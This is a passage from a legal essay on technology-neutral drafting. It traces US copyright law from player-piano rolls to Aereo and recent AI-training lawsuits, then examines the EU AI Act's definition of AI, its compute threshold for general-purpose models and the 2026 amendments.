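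Congress responded a year later by giving composers control over mechanical reproduction of their music. It also worried that the Aeolian Company would monopolise the market, because Aeolian had already signed exclusive agreements with many publishers. The Copyright Act of 1909 therefore included a compulsory licence. Once a composer let one manufacturer reproduce a song, any other could do so for two cents a copy.

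This narrow fix left the Court's definition of a copy in place and did not protect recordings themselves, which Congress did only in 1971. The two-cent rate stayed the same until 1978, though prices had risen severalfold. The 1909 Act also let owners of coin-operated machines play music in public without paying composers, unless the venue charged for admission. In 1909 such machines were novelties in amusement arcades, but the exemption later covered a large jukebox industry until 1978.

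### "Now known or later developed"

The Copyright Act of 1976 took the opposite approach. It protects works fixed in any tangible medium "now known or later developed", including media readable only with a machine. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) quotes the House committee's aim of avoiding "artificial and largely unjustifiable distinctions" based on a work's form. The committee had *White-Smith* in mind. It listed books, computer punch cards, microfilm and tape as forms a literary work could take.

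Congress worded the owner's rights just as broadly. In 1968 and 1974 the Supreme Court had held that cable companies did not "perform" the television programmes they relayed to subscribers. The 1976 Act overturned those decisions with a definition that covers sending a performance to the public "by means of any device or process". According to the House committee, this included devices "not yet in use or even invented". In return, Congress gave cable companies a compulsory licence, but it wrote the licence's terms for the cable systems of the time.

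In 1983 an appeals court applied the formula and held that copyright protected Apple's operating-system programs even though they were stored in chips that no person could read. A court bound by *White-Smith* would have had much more trouble reaching that result.

### Two laws for particular machines

Copyright protected the program in a chip but not the chip's layout, because a chip is a useful article. A rival could photograph each layer and reproduce the design for much less than it had cost to develop. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 gave designers a separate ten-year right in the "mask work", the three-dimensional pattern of a chip's layers. The name comes from the stencils, called masks, that manufacturers used to print the layers.

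Companies have rarely sued under the Act, and appeals courts have decided only two important infringement cases, in 1992 and 2005. The usual explanation is that chips gained more layers and smaller features, and became so dependent on each manufacturer's own process that copying the layout was no longer a cheap way to compete. The Act's definition still describes chips adequately, but the copying it targeted has largely disappeared. Other countries nevertheless adopted similar laws, because the United States protected foreign chips only if their home countries protected American ones. Since the 1990s, members of the World Trade Organization have had to protect chip layouts.

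The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 became a dead letter for a different reason, the way it defined its terms. Record companies feared digital tape because each copy was as good as the original. Under the Act, makers of digital recorders pay a levy to copyright owners and must install a system that blocks copies of copies. In return, consumers may record music for private use.

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of MP3 music. The record companies' association sued. In *RIAA v. Diamond* (1999) a federal appeals court worked through the statute's linked definitions:

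1. The Act covers a device only if its recording function exists primarily to make a "digital audio copied recording".
2. Such a recording has to reproduce a "digital musical recording".
3. A digital musical recording is an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, so an object that also holds computer programs does not qualify.
4. The Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive, which holds programs.

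The Rio was therefore not a recorder under the Act. The computer was not one either, because recording music is not its primary purpose. The record companies objected that anyone could now avoid the Act by passing music through a computer, but Congress had deliberately left computers out, as computer makers wanted. The court also thought that moving one's own music to a portable player was the kind of personal use the Act was meant to allow.

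Congress has not changed the definition. In 2020 another appeals court held that car makers owed no levy on dashboard systems that copied CDs, because the hard drives in those systems also contained software. Congress's inaction is further evidence against Ohm's prediction, but it may not have harmed the public, since a broader law might have required the makers of the first MP3 players to pay the levy and install copying controls.

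### Cablevision and Aereo

The broad language of 1976 met a different test when engineers began to design systems around it. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would sit in its own building instead of in the customer's home. Eight years later the Supreme Court ruled on Aereo, a start-up that let people watch broadcast television over the internet. The two systems worked in much the same way:

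1. A customer chose a programme from a menu.
2. The company's equipment made a separate copy of it for that customer, even if thousands of others had asked for the same programme.
3. The equipment streamed that copy only to the customer who had requested it.

Television and film companies argued that Cablevision was copying their programmes and performing them to the public. The appeals court rejected each argument in 2008. Cablevision's system held the incoming signal in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds, too short a time for the data to count as a fixed copy. The recordings did last, but the customer made them by pressing a button, as with a recorder at home. Only one household could receive the transmission from each recording, so the performance was not "to the public".

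Aereo built its system to fit this last holding. It installed thousands of coin-sized antennas and gave each subscriber exclusive use of one while watching. An engineer would ordinarily have used one large antenna and one copy. A dissenting appeals judge, who had also been the trial judge in the Cablevision case, called the design a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance", but the majority followed the Cablevision ruling.

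The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014). Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, began by explaining that Congress had rewritten the definition of performance in the 1976 Act to cover cable companies that picked up and relayed broadcasts. He reasoned that Aereo did much the same, and that what happened inside its equipment made no difference to viewers or broadcasters. He also held that a company could perform to the public through many separate transmissions if it sent the same programme to many unrelated people. Justice Scalia, dissenting, accused the majority of "guilt by resemblance" and argued that Aereo did not perform the programmes because its subscribers chose them.

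The cases came out differently partly because the facts differed. Cablevision had paid for the channels it carried and was adding a recorder, whereas Aereo had not paid for the programmes it offered almost live. The courts also applied different tests. The Cablevision court looked at who pressed the button and who could receive each stream, while the Supreme Court compared the whole service with cable television. Under the Cablevision test, a company could escape liability by adding unnecessary antennas. The Supreme Court's test is harder to evade, but its results are harder to predict, and the Court declined to decide how it applies to cloud storage or remote recorders.

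Aereo then asked for the compulsory licence that cable companies use. The Copyright Office refused because it thought the licence did not cover internet services, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy within five months of the Supreme Court's decision. Its service resembled cable closely enough to infringe a broadly worded right but not to qualify for a narrowly worded exception. Combining broad rights with narrow exceptions makes it easier for a statute to prohibit a new technology than to permit it.

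### Greenberg, Linford and Craig

Brad Greenberg made a general argument against this tendency in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016). Linford summarises the argument as four problems. The first is that Congress cannot predict whether applying copyright to an unforeseen technology will help or hurt, just as a farmer can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine. Neutral wording extends the owner's rights to the new technology anyway, so those rights may become too broad. Film studios, for example, opposed the home video recorder but later earned much of their income from selling videocassettes.

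The second problem Greenberg identifies is that a broad rule leaves many cases uncertain, and legislators who think the rule is future-proof won't clarify it. The third is that judges see the same technology differently. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all helped people download music without paying, but courts found different legal grounds for holding them liable, partly because their designs differed. Cablevision and Aereo also fit this criticism. Lastly, Greenberg thinks neutrality is something of a pretence, because presuming that old rights cover new businesses favours established ones.

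Greenberg would replace copyright owners' current rights with a right to exploit a work through listed categories of technology, such as devices for recording video. An agency would decide whether a new device was equivalent to one on the list. If it was not, then in most cases the developer would pay a fee set by the agency, and the copyright owner could not shut the device down.

Linford accepts most of the criticism but not the proposed solution. Each category would have unclear boundaries, and a court or agency would have to compare a new device with several of them. Owners could also wait a long time to learn whether they had any right. Linford's more practical suggestion is that courts use their existing power over remedies. Where a useful technology causes real harm, a judge could refuse to ban it and instead order its maker to pay for a licence. Judges could do this without a new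 statute, but they would have to set prices, which agencies may do better.

The history of US copyright supports Linford's doubts about listed categories. When Congress wrote such categories for digital recorders, it left out the device that mattered most. But the history also bears out one of Greenberg's fears. In the early 1980s Congress considered bills to legalise home video recording, then waited for the Supreme Court, which in 1984 allowed people to record programmes to watch later.

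Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, argues that the trouble comes from a poor understanding of what neutrality requires. Craig distinguishes three approaches, drawing mainly on Canadian cases. One, the restrictive approach, applies the statute's words to whatever happens inside the machine, so every copy the machine makes is a copy in law. Canada's Supreme Court took this approach in 2015 when it held that the temporary digital copies a broadcaster makes while preparing a programme count as reproductions.

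An intermediate approach aims at functional equivalence. In a 2012 case about song previews on music websites, the same court refused to count the total number of previews that customers had streamed. Digital services handle far more requests than a shop could, and the total would have counted against them for that reason alone.

Craig prefers an expansive approach, which also takes into account whether applying a right to the new technology serves the purposes of copyright. Craig thinks ignoring the differences between technologies can produce very unequal results, so rights may need to shrink or grow to keep the same balance, an idea borrowed from Kerr's work on the Fourth Amendment. This answers Greenberg's complaint about automatic extension. But it gives judges a lot of discretion, since they disagree about what copyright is for, and it makes their decisions harder to predict. American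 courts already do something similar when they apply fair use, the doctrine at the centre of the lawsuits over AI.

### Two rules written before generative AI

To train a large language model, a developer collects an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts the next word well. Collecting the text involves copying it, often including whole books. Copyright law in the United States and Europe already covers this copying, so the dispute is mainly about whether an exception allows it.

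The American exception is open-ended. Judges created fair use in the nineteenth century, and the 1976 Act lists four factors for deciding whether a use is fair:

- its purpose and character, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

Courts also ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. None of the four fair use factors refers to a specific technology, and a developer often cannot be sure whether a use is fair until a court has weighed all four.

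The exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive name an activity, text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and institutions such as libraries copy works for this purpose in scientific research. Article 4 extends the permission to everyone, including companies, but only for works they can lawfully access and whose owners have not reserved their rights. Owners who publish online should make the reservation machine-readable.

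The directive predates ChatGPT by more than three years. Lawmakers had in mind software that searches for patterns in articles, not systems that write new ones. But they defined mining by what it does rather than by the software used, so the definition can also cover model training. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats training as covered, since it requires model developers to have a policy for respecting owners' reservations.

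### The American cases

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books used to train Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the training and on how Anthropic had acquired the books. He held that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and was fair use, and he compared the authors' complaint about competition to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. He also held that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, but that downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not fair use.

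Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated books. The Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so damages for the roughly 482,000 books in the eventual class could in theory have exceeded $70 billion. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the titles and will receive about $3,000 per book, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the settlement as the largest known in a US copyright case. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

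Two days after that ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal court. Meta had also used pirated books, and thirteen authors sued it for training its Llama model on them. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but thought that Alsup had dismissed the effect on the market too quickly. He reasoned that a model can produce endless competing books and so reduce the demand for human ones. He expected this "market dilution" to make unlicensed training illegal in many cases. Meta nevertheless won on training because the authors had presented no meaningful evidence of dilution. The ruling did not resolve a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to other people while downloading them.

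*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* has gone furthest. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in judicial opinions. Ross Intelligence wanted to build an AI search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross hired a company to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question with good and bad answers, and the writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

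The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first thought that a jury should decide most of the case, but in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The amount Ross used counted in its favour, because Ross's users never saw the headnotes. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI* reports that Bibas gave most weight to market harm and found that Ross threatened both Westlaw's business and its chance to license data.

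On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and nearby states, upheld that ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appeals decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner. Ross's advertisements compared the two products. At the hearing, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross's side had conceded that "at some level" the two were the same to a user.

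Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by an association of copyright owners, treats it as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect the expression of an idea that people can express in only a few ways.

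The facts of the decision make it a poor guide for cases about chatbots. Ross's system generated no text and only retrieved passages from judicial opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than most works in the other lawsuits and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. *Ross* therefore doesn't contradict *Bartz*, but the trial judges in these cases disagreed about what counts as market harm. Bibas counted the lost chance to sell training data, while Alsup and Chhabria refused to. Chhabria would count market dilution, but Alsup rejected that theory.

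### The European cases

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google had trained its Gemini chatbot on the publisher's news articles and reproduced them in answers. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed, in a non-binding opinion, how the Court should decide the case.

Szpunar thought the Court should not answer the two questions on training. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He also reasoned that training was not an "online use" of the kind that press publishers can control. In case the Court disagreed, he advised that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training.

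Some scholars had argued the opposite. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* holds that generative uses fail the "three-step test", which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal sale of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concluded that the test did not require a narrower reading, but cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

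Szpunar's advice on the chatbot's answers was less favourable to Google. Gemini can search the web in real time and base an answer on the articles it retrieves. He thought this could infringe the publisher's right to control reproduction, depending on whether the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall and whether its answer reused the article's wording. Anyone may repeat facts, but an answer may infringe if it recognisably follows the article's form of expression so closely that readers no longer need the original. The provider is responsible if its business model inherently involves such copying or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it.

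Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. Before the opinion appeared, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, urged the Court to be cautious. The Court had not ruled by early December.

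National courts have had to consider whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from, a question that neither fair use nor the mining exception was designed to address. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the model contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction, even though the model stored them only as numerical probabilities. The court found that the mining exception covered the copies OpenAI made when it assembled its training data, but not the copies that remained in the model, because those were no longer needed for analysis. It also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

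A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that intangible software could be an infringing copy, but held that this model was not one because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, and the judge gave it permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

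Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the evidence. GEMA could retrieve whole passages from ChatGPT, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion had never stored a photograph. The question still resembles the one in *White-Smith*, because people cannot read a song in a model's weights, just as they could not read one in a perforated roll. The objection that the weights are unreadable would probably fail under the US definition of 1976, which covers copies that people can perceive "with the aid of a machine". A US court would still have to decide how much of a work a model must be able to reproduce before it counts as containing a copy.

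### Which approach has been clearer

Europe's specific exception makes it clearer than American law does whether developers may copy works for training. In Europe they generally may, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. The Munich court and Szpunar both accepted that the exception can cover training copies, though the Court of Justice could still disagree. American developers know only that two trial judges accepted training on the evidence before them and that an appeals court rejected it for a direct competitor.

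The advantage is greatest for pirated books. The directive limits the exception to "lawfully accessible" works, so a European developer can tell from the text that it doesn't cover books from a pirate site. In the United States, Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate wrong, while Chhabria thought the downloads had to be judged together with the training they were used for.

The directive is much less clear about how owners can refuse. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* contrasts court decisions from Hamburg and Amsterdam, which differ on whether a reservation of rights is addressed to people or to machines. In the Hamburg case, a stock-photo website had forbidden automated copying in ordinary English. The first court thought in 2024 that this might count as machine-readable because AI can now understand prose. A higher court later judged the matter by the software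 available in 2021, when the copying took place, and ruled against the photographer. What counts as "machine-readable" therefore changes as software improves.

A clearer rule is not necessarily fairer. Before generative AI, most authors had no reason to reserve their rights against it, and a reservation made now does not remove a book from a model already trained on it. Fair use lets a judge consider such harm, as Chhabria tried to do. *Bartz* led to payments for hundreds of thousands of books, but those payments were for piracy, and the settlement paid authors nothing for Anthropic's use of books it had bought and scanned.

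## The EU AI Act

The EU's 2019 copyright directive was not written with generative AI in mind, but its functional definition of text and data mining could cover it anyway. The EU AI Act of 2024 was also meant to cover unforeseen developments, although its title names a technology. The Act applies to companies and public bodies that supply or use "AI systems" in the EU, so its reach depends heavily on how it defines that term.

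The Act mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It prohibits a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, it sets requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. It requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated images, and it adds no new duties for most other systems.

### Whether existing law was enough

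When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, existing EU law already applied to many uses of AI. Product-safety law required machines and medical devices to be safe, whatever controlled them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricted important decisions about people made by computers alone. Equality law prohibited employers from discriminating, whether or not they used software.

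The Commission accepted that these laws applied but thought them too hard to enforce against AI. Its overview page, *AI Act*, still calls existing legislation "insufficient" and explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. A rejected job applicant may therefore be unable to show that the decision was unfair. Product-safety law had a different weakness. It largely assumed that a product stays the same after it is sold, but software can change through updates or further learning.

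Two earlier cases suggest that equality law, at least, could already deal with discrimination by algorithms without a law written for them. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender whose statistical scoring had counted a man's sex, native language and place of residence against him. In 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory because it treated riders who missed a shift through illness or a strike the same as riders who simply hadn't turned up. But the Finnish applicant had asked why the lender refused him, and trade unions brought the Italian case. People who don't know that a system has scored them are much less likely to sue. The better argument for the Act was that someone should check risky systems before they do harm. In Bennett Moses's terms, that is a need for special rules, not a legal gap.

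According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), its 2020 policy paper on AI drew comments from more than 1,250 stakeholders. In the accompanying survey, 42% of respondents wanted a new framework, 33% thought existing laws might need adapting, and only 3% considered them fully sufficient. The more serious disagreement was about how much to add to existing law. In October 2020, fourteen governments, including those of France, the Netherlands and Sweden, called for mainly voluntary measures. The Commission considered a voluntary label and separate rules for each sector, but chose a single law with binding requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest.

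### From a list of techniques to a functional definition

The European Commission described AI in 2021 as a "family of computer programming techniques" and conceded that its precise definition was "highly contested". Its proposal dealt with this by listing the techniques. The text appears, with comments from three governments, in a Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). An annex set out three groups:

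- machine learning, in which software learns from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that human specialists have supplied;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission would have had delegated power to update this list as technology developed. The list was so wide that "statistical approaches", read literally, could include a sales forecast in a spreadsheet. This made it less useful to developers, who should be able to check easily from a list whether the law applies.

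The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament replaced the list with a functional definition close to the OECD's November 2023 revision of its own definition. The table compares the 2021 wording, which Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) also quotes, with the final text.

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
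| Kind of thing | "software" | "a machine-based system" |
| How it works | "developed with one or more of the techniques" in the annex | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Independence | Not mentioned | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Learning after release | Not mentioned | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Goals | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
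| Outputs | "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing the environments they interact with" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |

Most of the new words in the definition exclude very little, so "infers" is the only one that separates AI from ordinary software. The definition says a system "may" adapt after release, so one that never changes still qualifies. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and even a program that needs a person to type in the data has some autonomy if it works out the answer by itself. The change from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit" objectives widens the definition, since a system can acquire goals that nobody wrote down through its training data.

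The preamble explains the word partly by excluding systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It then names two kinds of technique that make inference possible, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These are the first two groups from the 2021 list; the preamble omits the third, statistics.

### The Commission's guidelines

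The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published draft guidelines on it four days later. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), followed in July. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The guidelines place four kinds of software outside the definition, even though some of it can infer "in a narrow manner":

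- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, for instance by approximating part of a weather simulation;
- basic data processing, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules without learning from data;
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

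Under the heading of optimisation, the guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods", which statisticians have used for generations. According to the guidelines, such methods do not go beyond basic data processing, and one sign of this is their long and established use. This is an odd test for a law meant to be technology-neutral, because it ignores what a system does to people and implies that a technique could stop being AI once it is old enough. The US Supreme Court similarly limited its ruling in *Kyllo* to devices that the public did not generally use.

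The treatment of human-written rules is also hard to follow. The definition excludes a program that applies fixed rules but includes an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which reasons from rules that doctors supplied. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic behind the examples and argued that the guidelines had magnified a contradiction already in the preamble. The day after the guidelines were published, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The Commission argues that no complete list is possible and that each system needs its own assessment, and it has promised to update the guidelines as new cases arise (European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*).

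Under the 2021 proposal, the Commission could have removed statistical methods from the law only through a formal amendment, which Parliament or the Council could have blocked. The final Act gives the Commission no power to amend the definition. The Commission has nevertheless told companies that logistic regression is not AI, in a document that neither institution can veto. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission made this exclusion on request. The functional definition therefore reduced the Commission's formal authority but may have increased its practical influence, although a court could still reject its interpretation.

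### Three ways to refuse a loan

Suppose a bank wants software to decide who gets a loan. It could use logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will fail to repay:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × existing debt + *b*₃ × missed payments

The bank feeds in records of past loans, and the software finds the weights (the *b*s) that best fit what happened. It then applies the formula to new applicants and refuses those whose probability is too high.

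The bank's staff could instead write the rules themselves, such as refusing anyone with two missed payments or with debts above half a year's income. Or the bank could give the application to a large language model and ask for a recommendation.

| System | 2021 proposal | Final Act, as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Covered as a statistical approach | Apparently outside, though the text of the Act points the other way |
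| Hand-written rules | Covered if they count as a logic-based approach | Outside if the program only executes them; inside if it is an expert system that reasons from them |
| Large language model | Covered as machine learning | Covered, because it learned from data and generates content |

The logistic regression is the hardest of the three to classify. Its weights come from data, and under the preamble, inference includes the ability to derive a model from data. The Act also lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and logistic regression is the traditional way to do it. If the method is not AI, this entry does not cover many of the systems it seems to describe. The guidelines do not mention credit scores, and their sentence on regression concerns systems that improve or accelerate optimisation. A court could reasonably decide that a bank's assessment of its customers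 does not fit that description.

The rules engine is easier to classify, but it shows how small the distinction can be. If the program checks each rule and stops, it only executes instructions. If one rule labels people with two missed payments "unreliable", another refuses unreliable people who have no guarantor, and the software works out which rules to combine, it begins to resemble an expert system, although both versions may give the same applicants the same answers.

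The method makes little difference to a person who needs the loan, and the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not depend on it. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The GDPR rule can cover all three systems, but it is weaker in other respects. It does not require anyone to test the software before using it, and it does not apply where a person really makes the decision.

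### A model with no intended use

The 2021 proposal's definition of AI clearly included language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, because they use machine learning. It was harder to determine which duties applied to them. The duties for a system depended on its intended purpose, and a model that can summarise a contract, write a poem or rank job applicants has no particular purpose.

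A start-up that built a recruitment tool on another developer's model would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on training data, even though it had not chosen the data and perhaps could not inspect them. The model's developer, which knew much more, would have had no clear duties unless it marketed the model for a listed use.

Governments noticed this before ChatGPT existed. A Council draft of November 2021 mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to clarify that being general did not by itself bring a system under the Act. By 6 December 2022, when it adopted its negotiating position, the Council had moved towards regulating general-purpose AI but left the details for later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and its popularity turned a technical question into one of the main disputes over the law. In June 2023, Parliament voted for specific duties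 on developers of what it called foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties, preferring codes of conduct. The negotiators agreed in December on a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the resulting law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Its developer must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The start-up in the example can now demand some of the information it needs.

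### The threshold of 10^25

Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The drafters had to decide how to identify these models.

The Act combines a broad standard with a numerical threshold. The standard covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold,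 using criteria such as the number of users.

This combination makes the rule easier to apply, because a developer can estimate its computing before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure in advance what the model will be able to do. But computing is only a rough guide to capability. The capability standard also rises with the best models, so a model that was advanced in 2023 may no longer meet it, while the computing threshold stays fixed and more companies pass it. In December 2023 the Commission thought that GPT-4, and probably Google's Gemini, were the only models above the threshold. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

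The drafters expected this, and told the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Its delegated powers vary a good deal from one part of the Act to another:

- It can change the compute threshold and add other indicators of capability.
- It can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight areas that the list already contains, such as education and employment, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing entries. It can also remove uses.
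- It cannot add a prohibited practice. It must review the prohibitions every year, but Parliament and the Council have to pass any change.

Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The Commission has the most freedom over technical details, where speed matters, and the least over outright bans. Adding a high-risk area beyond the existing eight would still require new legislation.

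### The delay of 2026

The EU changed the rules on high-risk systems before they applied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June as 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstaining. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It postpones the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year to 2 August 2028.

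The main reason was a shortage of technical standards. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the European standards bodies to work out what this means in practice. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026. The Act's broad wording let legislators finish it without settling the technical details, but companies could not easily comply until someone had settled them.

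The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, warns that the exemption gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline.

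The amendments also moved machinery out of the Act's general regime, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate law on machines. The official reason was to avoid overlapping rules. EDRi attributes the change to intense pressure from industry and the German government, and fears that machine-safety rules will miss problems such as worker surveillance. Both explanations may be true, and the change shows that an industry can win special treatment even under a law designed to apply to every sector.

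Another amendment brought back a list of techniques. Independent bodies will check some high-risk systems before sale, and each body must state which kinds it is competent to assess. To describe those kinds, a new annex contains "AI technology-specific codes" for expert systems, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI and "other emerging AI technologies", including AI agents. The Commission can amend the codes. Naming techniques makes more sense here than it did in 2021, because an inspector who understands image recognition may know little about language models. Also, the law still applies to a system if its technique is missing from the list.

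### The ban on "nudifiers"

A nudifier is an app that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not mention such apps. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X caused a public outcry by using its Grok chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council added a ban on nudifiers to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included an equivalent one.

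The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers selling or using AI that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing the intimate parts of "an identifiable natural person", or showing such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The system is lawful if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material.

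A further paragraph limits the ban, which could otherwise outlaw every capable image generator, since somebody could misuse almost any of them. A supplier breaks the ban only if making such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification and the supplier has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make the material.

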